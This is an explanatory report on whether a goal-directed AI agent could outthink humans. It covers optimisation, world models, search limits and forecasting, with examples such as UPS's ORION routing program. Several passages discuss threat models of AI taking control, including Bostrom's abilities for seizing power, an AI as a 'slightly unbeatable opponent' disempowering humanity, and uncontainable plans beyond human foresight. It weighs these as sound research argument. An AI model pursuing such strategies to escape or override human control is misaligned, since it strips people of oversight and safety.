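# Can an AI with a goal and free choice of actions outthink humans, and how powerful would it need to be?

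## What it means to give an AI a goal and let it choose its actions

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal from a person and chooses its own steps towards it. One argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is that such a system, if it can choose freely among a very large number of actions, will find plans that humans can neither match nor foresee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument concerns what happens to the variables a goal leaves out. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* (2017), he locates the danger in "the ability to make high-quality decisions".

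This report asks whether an AI that has a goal and chooses its own actions can outthink humans, and how large an advantage it would need for different goals and against different opposition. Answering either question requires fixed definitions of "goal", "intelligence" and "outthink". Whether the AI's goals would be harmful is a separate dispute.

### A delivery fleet as an example

The parcel company UPS plans its delivery rounds with a program named ORION, which Holland, Levis and colleagues describe in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017). Every morning ORION gives each of about 55,000 drivers an order in which to visit the day's stops, typically 140 to 160.

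An objective is the formal version of a goal: a quantity that designers build or train a system to make as large as possible. For the goal "deliver the parcels efficiently", ORION's objective is a total that the program is designed to make as small as possible, which is the same as making its negative as large as possible. The total adds up driver time, mileage, waiting time, and penalties for each late delivery and for reaching a customer much earlier or later in the round than usual.

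An action here is the choice of one order of stops. The action space, the set of all actions open to the system at a given moment, is enormous. Even 120 stops allow about 10<sup>198</sup> different orders. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* compares the number of orders with the number of nanoseconds in the Earth's history. For 120 stops, the number of orders is larger by a factor of roughly 10<sup>170</sup>.

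Optimisation means searching through options for those that score best on an objective. No computer can check every possible route, so a practical search covers only a tiny fraction of them. Exact methods were too slow for UPS, because a van leaves as soon as it is full and one idle minute per driver per day would cost the company 15 million dollars a year. Its routing system, ORION, instead uses local search, a family of methods that change part of a complete route and mostly keep the changes that improve its score. This produces a good route but doesn't guarantee the best one.

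The program needs a world model to score a route before anyone has driven it. A world model is whatever a system uses to predict the results of its actions. ORION's is a map with travel times. Zhu (2026) stresses in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model can leave out most of the world as long as it includes what is relevant to the decision.

The planning horizon is how far ahead a plan's payoff lies, in steps or in time. ORION's horizon ends when the van returns in the evening. Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence* that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess. Designers often set the horizon indirectly, through a discount factor that shrinks a reward a little more for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 at ten steps ahead and about 0.004 at a hundred, so in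 practice the system plans about twenty steps ahead and ignores anything later.

ORION's first version failed its field tests because its map was inaccurate and its objective was incomplete. The map put customers in the wrong places and misjudged travel times. The objective left out consistency and businesses' delivery times, so the order of stops changed from day to day, drivers lost time hunting for parcels in the van, and businesses got their deliveries late in the afternoon. UPS corrected the maps with GPS data, added the penalty for departing from the usual order, and increased the penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. A more thorough search with the old map and objective would have produced routes just as unusable.

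### The choice rule

These parts fit together in one rule. Write *A* for the action space, *h* for the history (everything the system has observed and done so far) and *U* for the value of the objective. The system picks the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \mid h, a\,\right]$$

For each available action, the AI uses its world model to work out the possible outcomes and their probabilities, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. In Zhu's fuller version, *U* is a sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. Because the value of a first step depends on the steps that follow it, the AI searches for a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

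Suppose one route always takes eight hours, while another takes seven hours on four days out of five and ten hours on the fifth. The second averages 7.6 hours, so a planner that minimises expected time picks it. If the roads stay the same but the planner adds a three-hour penalty for any trip longer than nine hours, the second route's average rises to 8.2 hours and the planner picks the first.

Following the rule does not guarantee a good outcome. Russell and Norvig (1995) use it to define an ideal rational agent in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook. They distinguish rationality from omniscience with the example of a man who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. His choice was rational given the evidence he had. Looking both ways first is also an available action, and the rule favours it whenever the information is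 worth more than the delay. A system that follows the rule will therefore investigate as well as act, but its expectations are only as good as its world model.

### Goal-directed behaviour without a stored goal

UPS engineers wrote ORION's objective as a formula, and the program uses that formula. With neural networks, including the language models inside most current agents, a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs score well on an objective. That objective is part of the training procedure, and the finished network does not necessarily contain a copy of it.

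*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a bottle cap to illustrate the difference between an optimizer and something that has been optimized. The cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching itself. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through options and scores them against an objective represented inside it. Good results alone can't establish whether a given network does this, because it depends on how the network works internally.

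It can still make sense to call the network's behaviour goal-directed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises some objective. In the paper's example, cheese is placed at random to the left or right of a mouse. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, assuming that it is after the cheese predicts every move, and the mouse scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be due to chance.

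In a purely behavioural test, an agent that lacks skill can look as if it lacks a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a small language model steer through grids towards a goal square. Its accuracy fell as the grids grew and filled with walls, but did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored them, as one would expect from an agent with a steady aim and limited skill. The aim was not perfectly steady, though. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. From the network's internal activity, the researchers also recovered a rough map of the agent's own position and the goal's, and the moves broadly fitted the map. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both the behavioural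 and the internal tests. For a question about ability, the behavioural sense of having a goal is enough, because a chess program can win without containing any representation of winning.

Success at long plans does, however, imply something about what is inside. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof offers the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that" and records which branch it pursues. A competent agent tends to pursue the likelier branch, so its choices give away the probabilities. Suppose the agent can handle up to *n* sub-goals in a row, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. Then its choices reveal the probability *P* of any one-step change in the environment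 with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half and a shortfall of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.05 when *n* is 201. Nobody can recover a world model from an agent that aims only at the immediate next step. The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes a finite world with fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Long-range competence therefore requires an accurate world model, and no agent can have that competence where nobody can learn such a model.

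### Two senses of intelligence

In one sense, intelligence is skill at reaching goals. Legg and Hutter compared existing definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in much the same way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The other sense is broad understanding, which includes grasping what things mean and being able to ask whether a goal is worth having.

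The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for catastrophic risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI would escape human control relies on broad intelligence, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies only on skill at reaching goals. They argue that a system with broad intelligence would think about ethics and might drop a destructive goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill at reaching goals is enough for both claims, because a system that reconsiders its goal can judge it only by that same goal and will usually keep it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, prefer to avoid the word "intelligence" and write instead of a "machine superoptimizer", which may have no sentience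 or understanding.

Häggström is right about ability, at least, because a plan works or fails regardless of what the planner comprehends. The argument needs the first sense. But the phrase "wide range of environments" brings back some of the second, because a system that cannot learn how suppliers or voters behave will have a poor world model for any plan that involves them. ORION orders delivery stops well but can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter make the same point about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which a change in the rules of chess would have disabled, while Garry Kasparov would have remained a formidable player. Whether one system can have the necessary breadth in every field is a separate dispute.

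### What "outthink" means, and compared with whom

A system outthinks humans at some goal if it reaches that goal more often than humans with comparable information and resources. The information and resources must be comparable because a system can succeed for reasons other than better thinking. Russell and Norvig remark that a pedestrian with a radar for falling cargo doors would do better than one without it, but would be no more rational. Similarly, an AI could win because it had private data or a hundred times the budget. Those advantages would make it more powerful, but they would not be evidence that it plans better.

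"Humans" also needs specifying. The human baseline may be one expert, an organised group such as a company that divides and checks the work, or humans aided by other AI. ORION adjusts routes better than drivers do on average, and in one case its route was 30 miles shorter, but some drivers still beat it. The organisation was harder to beat. UPS's industrial engineers had long laid out a standard route for each area, and ORION's plans became usable only after its builders worked those routes into the program. People working with ORION then did better than the program had done at first. Depots kept improving in their second year because planners used its output to redraw the standard routes and divide parcels among the vans more sensibly. Holland and colleagues, who all work for UPS, report no controlled comparison of the three, so their ranking is clearer than the size of the differences between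 them.

Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of opponent. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-science contest in which 29 teams could use any AI tools they liked. The researchers afterwards entered AI systems working alone, and the best of these would have come ninth, well above the median team. Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential. But the AI coding agents had ten minutes per challenge and the teams had ten days, which may explain much of the gap between the AI systems and the top teams. The comparison with the median team favours the AI systems, because a team scored zero on every challenge it skipped. Since no group had to work without AI, the contest doesn't show how AI systems compare with unaided people.

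*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, controlled its human comparison more tightly. It recruited 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading. At least two of them attempted each task, under the same limits on computing and time and with the same AI coding assistant, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt became the human score, which is a higher standard than the average expert's score. Details like these can reverse a test's conclusion, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's.

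The size of a system's advantage matters, as well as whether it has one. Holland and colleagues expected ORION to save UPS 100 million miles a year and, counting driver time, 300 to 400 million dollars. Spread over 55,000 drivers and 250 working days, the miles saved come to about seven per driver per day. An advantage this small is profitable because UPS gains it millions of times a year and nobody is trying to stop the vans. A system that had only one attempt at its goal, against people working to prevent it, would need a much larger advantage.

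## The case that searching over many options yields superhuman plans

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the reason to expect a much larger advantage than ORION's. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Good called this process an intelligence explosion.

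Good defines the machine as one that outthinks people, including at planning, and then works out what would follow. He doesn't explain what would make the machine better. He also compares it with one clever man at a time, although people usually design machines in large organisations. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later paper by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, refers instead to "agencies", a term that includes well-coordinated groups.

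### What optimisation does to the variables an objective omits

Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

A fixed budget shows why. Suppose a company lets a program divide 90 million dollars among ten uses, with the objective of maximising output. Output depends on only three of the uses: machinery, staff and materials. The other seven include fire safety and cleaning up the river beside the factory. In general form, the program solves

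$$\max f(x_1,\dots,x_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1+\dots+x_n=B,\; x_i\ge 0$$

where *B* is the budget and *f* rises with spending on each of the first *k* uses. If a proposed division gives the river any money at all, moving that money to machinery raises output, so the division was not the best one. The best division therefore gives nothing to any of the seven omitted uses. If output is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts that matter, machinery, staff and materials get 30 million each. Suppose the company then requires at least 2 million for every use. The program gives each of the seven exactly 2 million and divides the other 76 million among the three.

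Russell is right to say "often", because the result depends on the shared budget. If the river had its own fund that nobody could move, the program would have no reason to touch it. But most activities compete for money, land, energy or time, so shared budgets are common.

The claim looks weaker when the objective asks for an ordinary amount of something instead of as much as possible. A program that has to keep 15 pallets of paper in a warehouse has no obvious use for the river's money. However, deliveries arrive late and customers order without warning, so the stock *v* fluctuates. If the objective is −(*v* − 15)², its expected value is

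$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(v-15)^2\right] = -\mathrm{Var}(v) - \left(\mathbb{E}[v]-15\right)^2$$

The second term disappears once the average stock is 15. The first still improves with anything that makes the stock steadier, such as spare warehouses or control over the suppliers, so a moderate target for the stock still rewards making its variance as small as possible. How much this matters depends on the scoring. If the program instead scores 1 whenever the stock is between 10 and 20, and ordinary management achieves that 99% of the time, all further control is worth at most 0.01, and a small penalty for spending would outweigh it.

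*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects on different grounds, arguing that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly. A very capable system would know that it might be wrong about physics or hidden rivals, so it would gather knowledge first and avoid steps it couldn't reverse. Textbook optimisation lets the solver try any value at any time, but in reality some choices permanently rule out others.

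Commenters on the essay reply that gathering knowledge takes resources too, and that building a telescope better than any existing one could use up a good part of the Earth's. They also point out that a system could take control of the planet without killing anyone and decide later whether to do anything irreversible. The essay concedes that caution probably wouldn't improve humanity's chances. In the budget example, an uncertain program might keep some money in reserve for future output, but it would still spend nothing on the river unless it suspected that a dirty river could reduce output. So caution changes when the program spends money and on what, but it doesn't make the program give weight to anything its objective omits.

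One commenter proposes dividing all work into short tasks and erasing the system's memory after each. This would remove the long planning horizon that makes control of resources attractive. Another commenter doubts that most of the valuable work people want from AI can be divided this way.

Russell's claim is about side effects, and it holds for very simple programs. An ordinary spreadsheet solver would cut the river's funding to zero, and an accountant could predict that result. ORION's first version produced unusable routes, which shows that a system can neglect what people care about and also plan badly. Russell's claim alone therefore doesn't show that an AI would plan better than people.

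### The premises

Assembled from Good, Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky, the argument has five premises:

1. The system has a goal, and an objective expresses it well enough to rank outcomes.
2. The system can choose among very many actions, including some that no human would consider.
3. Its world model predicts results well enough to rank those actions.
4. It can search enough of the actions to find some that rank near the top.
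5. The world rewards better plans. Outcomes depend on the choice of plan, and the best plans do much better than the ones people would find.

These premises are meant to show that the system will reach its goal more often than people could, by means they would not have foreseen. But people also have goals, many possible actions, world models and some ability to search, so the conclusion follows only if the machine's options, model and search are together better than those of the people it is compared with. The next section discusses the strongest doubts about the fifth premise.

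### Why a machine might plan better than people

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives several reasons to expect such an advantage. It defines superintelligences as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many very general fields. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) complains that Bostrom declares AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods and successes. The complaint is partly fair, because most of the book's reasons concern advantages a digital mind could have rather than what any known method will produce.

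*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises a chapter in which Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually create the others. He also argues that machines have room to exceed people, partly because of their hardware. Electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. People could also copy a digital mind as often as they liked, and some kinds of AI could share memories.

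Speed and copying mainly increase the amount of search. Speed also lets a system learn more from existing data, but it can't shorten a drug trial or a harvest. Copies help only to the extent that the work can be divided. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Higher quality would help most, because the system could have a better world model and think of actions that nobody had considered. Quality is also the hardest to specify, and *Superintelligence 5* notes that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of an intellect by a given factor.

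Science offers some evidence about what extra minds achieve. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimates that the number of scientists grew by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while significant advances per scientist fell by about as much. The commenter blames poor organisation, which a machine collective might avoid. A graphene researcher replies that the easy discoveries are gone. Many laboratories could do the first graphene experiments, but each of the researcher's later experiments was much more complicated than the last. If the researcher is right, a machine collective would face the same decline. The estimate is weak evidence about the size of the effect because it depends on which advances are counted as significant.

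*Superintelligence 8*, another guide in the series, summarises Bostrom's list of the six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. "Strategizing", the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, is closest to the argument from search. The others include hacking, social manipulation and technology research. Bostrom counts such an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a far higher bar than exceeding those of one expert or one company.

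Bostrom's historical evidence that intelligence produces power is the rise of humans. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, replies that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no such power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a human is to a mouse. The history shows that more intelligence can bring much more power, but not how much power a given increase in intelligence would bring.

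### Many actions and a small edge

A panel of levers makes the relation between the number of actions and the accuracy of the world model easier to see. Each lever has one right setting. Setting it correctly gains 1 point and setting it wrongly loses 1. A planner that gets each lever right with probability *p* gains on average *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, per lever. With *k* levers its expected gain is

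$$k(2p-1)$$

If each lever set correctly gains a point and each one set wrongly loses a point, a person who sets 5 levers with 90% accuracy gains 4 points on average. A machine with 100 levers needs only 52% accuracy to match that, and at 60% it gains 20 points. At 49% it loses 2 points, and at 50% it gains nothing, however many levers it has. If the machine can leave a lever alone for no gain or loss, extra levers can't hurt it as long as it knows how accurate it is, but they can if it overrates its accuracy.

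The person and the machine both average 4 points, but the person is more reliable. The machine's total has a standard deviation of about 10, and it ends with a net loss about 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the person. The person's plan is therefore much safer for a goal that allows only one attempt. But with 10,000 levers and the same accuracy of 0.52, the machine's chance of a net loss falls to about 0.003%.

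That last figure holds only if the machine's errors are independent. If every setting depends on the same assumption about how the panel works, and that assumption is wrong, all 10,000 settings are spoiled.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* relies on the same accumulation of small advantages. It argues that an AI could disempower humanity by making slightly but consistently better decisions than any combination of people opposing it. Its example is the team video game Dota 2, where player ratings reach about 14,000. If each additional 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning, a top player has odds of 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561 to 1, in a game among players rated 2,000. But those odds come from a gap of 12,000 points. A gap of 1,500 gives odds of only three to one, so the example doesn't show that a slight edge in overall skill is enough. A slight edge per decision can be enough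 if the decisions are numerous and their results add up. Dota players can also start a new game after every loss, while someone attempting an irreversible plan may not get another try.

### Why the search has to be guided

In the simple panel, each lever's effect doesn't depend on the others. A planner that sees its score after every change can set the levers one at a time, in about a hundred tests. If the levers interact, the best setting of one may depend on all the rest. The planner then faces 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Testing a billion of them per second would take roughly 40 trillion years.

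How far a planner can shorten this depends on how the levers interact. Suppose they come in 20 groups of five and only levers in the same group interact. Each group has 32 combinations, so 640 tests are enough. But the planner has to know or learn the groups as part of its world model. A planner that changes one lever at a time can get stuck. If two levers lose a point each when moved separately but gain 5 when moved together, it will never find the gain. In the worst case, one combination wins and all the others score the same. A failed test then rules out only the combination tested, so even the best planner needs about 2<sup>99</sup> tests on average.

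Most real problems have some structure. In *counting arguments and ai*, segyges discusses an argument that no machine-learning system can imitate conversation better than chance, because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10<sup>270</sup> possible situations. segyges replies that almost all of those possibilities are nonsense that no sensible algorithm would produce, and that similar behaviours tend to have similar results. The same argument would rule out phone autocorrect, which works. The reply also limits how much the second premise can contribute, because if nearly all of an enormous action space is useless, its size doesn't show how much a planner could gain from it.

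Blind search, which tries options at random and keeps the best, has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose the values of the options follow a normal distribution. The second column of the table gives the average value of the best option, in standard deviations above the mean, when the planner can measure value perfectly. The other columns give the average true value of the top-scoring option when the planner sees only a noisy score. Each of these figures is the one in the second column multiplied by the correlation between score and value.

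| Options tried | Perfect score | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Going from a thousand options to a million takes a thousand times as much work and improves the chosen plan by at most about 1.6 standard deviations. If a planner is choosing from a hundred options and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their true values, it would gain slightly more from scoring those options perfectly than from expanding the search to a million.

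Search also favors options whose value the planner has overestimated. If the errors in the scores are as large as the real differences between options, the top-scoring option of a million scores about 6.9 on average but is worth only about 3.4. A planner that treats such scores as accurate becomes overconfident, and searching more widely makes the overestimate larger.

On the original panel of 100 independent levers, random settings score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of a million random settings scores a little under 50. The guided planner uses the fact that the levers are independent to test them one at a time, and reaches the full 100 points in about a hundred tests, a ten-thousandth as many.

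People plan some of their most important projects without a good way to score their options. *Playing in the dark* gives the example of the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, brought in a group of young quantitative analysts, the "Whiz Kids". The record shows careful reasoning at every step, but the planners had no reliable way to measure progress, and the outcome was catastrophic. We can't compare them with a less talented team in the same war, so we can't conclude that their ability didn't help, but the example does show that able planners can fail badly when they can't tell which of their options are working.

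### Plans that people would not foresee

Another conclusion of the argument is that people would fail to foresee the machine's plans. Yudkowsky's account starts from the idea of a rich domain. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich relative to human intelligence to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and its known rules don't let people easily prove that a given event or goal is out of reach.

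Tic-tac-toe as a set of abstract rules meets neither condition. Chess meets the first, but its rules still exclude many options, such as bribing the referee. A real game of tic-tac-toe against a human in a room is richer than abstract chess or Go, because a player could distract, bribe or threaten the opponent. Physical machines are similarly open-ended. *Rich domain* mentions a case in which an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by varying and selecting them, used transistors to form a radio that served as part of a clock circuit.

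Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over, because it can only make chess moves. The program is therefore uncontainable in chess but easily containable in the wider world. An AI with access to the internet and a bank account isn't limited so narrowly, and whoever gives it that access makes much of the argument's second premise true.

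A plan can be unforeseeable without being good. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a longer version of Yudkowsky's account, points out that an agent less competent than a human can still surprise people by searching parts of the space of options that they find hard to search. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. The algorithm that produced the radio circuit, for example, had no general advantage over engineers, but it tried arrangements that they would not have. Conversely, a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't surprise or beat anyone who knows the basic strategy.

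In a stronger kind of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know. Arbital gives the example of a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand the idea of running river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. People couldn't protect themselves from an agent with that kind of advantage by reviewing its plans in advance. But people learned that physics through centuries of experiments as well as thought. An AI would need to do comparable experiments, or find the missing facts in data that people already have.

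### Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

People can't foresee exactly what a stronger planner will do, so it may seem odd to be confident that it will succeed. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, explains why they can't. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a weaker player can't predict a stronger one's exact moves. A commenter objects that a patient person could work through the program's calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but no one could finish in time to use the answer.

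*Belief in Intelligence* uses a drive to the airport in an unfamiliar city to explain how someone can predict the outcome of a plan without predicting its steps. The passenger can't predict a single turn, but can be confident of arriving by knowing only that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. If the trip started from a different house, the driver would take different turns and still reach the airport, because the driver picks each turn for where it leads.

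Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more exact with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator then has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the spectator should conclude that it saw something good that the spectator had missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

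Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares apply this reasoning to superintelligence. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that they can easily predict that the chess program Stockfish 17 will beat them, even though its moves are hard to predict. They expect the same of AIs that steer the real world. Adler's review of the book explains its distinction between "hard calls" about paths and "easy calls" about endpoints. For example, an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, although nobody can predict the movements of its molecules.

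A system doesn't need much intelligence to justify this kind of confidence. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compares the driver with a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the room will stay at about 20°C. The result is predictable because the system keeps adjusting its actions until it reaches its target. A record of doing so under varying conditions justifies the prediction. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, had such a record against ordinary masters, so people could predict that he would win without knowing how.

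The reasoning is uninformative where that record is missing. Stockfish's strength has been measured over a great many games under fixed rules. No AI has a comparable record of taking control of a country against organised resistance. If "smart enough" means "able to succeed against any opposition", predicting that a smart enough AI would succeed only repeats the definition. The legal-affairs site Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain more generally that the book lacks the evidence its title calls for. The three have a stake, since they wrote the essay to answer people who say that their own AI work will destroy the world.

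A good record also supports predictions only for conditions like those that produced it. Stockfish's record applies to chess games that start from equal positions. In the airport example, the passenger can be confident because the driver has made similar trips and the roads are open. If a flood has closed every road to the airport, the passenger can't use the driver's skill to predict whether they will catch the flight.

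## The case that an unpredictable world limits what better planning can gain

Comparing more plans helps a planner little if nobody can predict what any of them will lead to. This is the main doubt about the fifth premise, that the world rewards better plans. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman use it to argue against an AI takeover in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. But they think the real world is too chaotic to reward "three-dimensional chess", their name for strategies too elaborate for people to follow. They conclude that an AI would have no large advantage in running a company or a country.

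### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman divide goals mainly by how soon someone can judge the result. Winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge that carries a given load and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals. Maximising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Designing a bridge counts as short-term even though the bridge may have to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it.

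The division between short-term and long-term work fits some occupations badly. Barak and Edelman classify scientific work as short-term because a paper can stand on its own. A commenter on their essay replies that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but that it was far from obvious the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

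Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They doubt that it would dominate, because it would face people with powerful AIs that have short-term goals. They argue that people would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than all other AIs in several key fields.

They illustrate this with two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. An AI adviser can simulate decisions and explain them in terms of something measurable, for example that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. The AI chief executive's advantage would have to come from strategies with no short explanation and no measurable progress along the way, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. A board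 would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman business intuition, but nothing in deep learning had pointed to one when they wrote. (A later section covers experiments in which AI agents run businesses.)

They also argue that people could check an adviser's reasoning, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, though it took scientific revolutions to discover. Checking works well for a proof or a program, but less well for a ten-year strategy, which by their own definition nobody can assess with confidence in advance.

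### How much a better forecast gains

Barak and Edelman compare long-term planning with weather forecasting. The atmosphere is sensitive to initial conditions, which means that two nearly identical states grow steadily further apart. Suppose a forecast starts with an error *e*, the error doubles every *T* days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*. It then stays useful for

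$$t = T\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

days. Measuring the starting state *k* times more precisely adds *T* log<sub>2</sub> *k* days. If errors double every two days, a thousandfold gain in precision adds about 20 days, and a millionfold gain adds about 40. Seeing a whole year further would take measurements about 10<sup>55</sup> times as precise.

A better forecaster has the largest advantage when predicting a moderate time ahead. In the table below, errors double every two days, and a useless forecast has an error of 1. The better forecaster starts with one-eighth of the simple forecaster's error.

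| Days ahead | Simple forecaster's error | Better forecaster's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The better forecast has an advantage only in the middle period, because both forecasts are good at first and both are useless after day 16. Barak and Edelman quote similar advice from Philip Tetlock, who is known for his forecasting tournaments. He recommends spending effort on questions of middling difficulty, because simple rules can answer the easy ones and no method can answer the hardest. But a temporary lead can be enough to win a contest. The better forecaster in the table has six days when its forecasts are useful and its rival's aren't, and an army or a trader could gain a great deal in that time.

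Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in whose early model of the atmosphere errors doubled every five days. The usual explanation for a fixed limit is that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, no amount of precision would add more than four days.

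Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to test how far ahead weather can be predicted. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than the originals. On a subset of 61 dates, with more precise arithmetic and a longer adjustment period, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and showed some skill until day 33.

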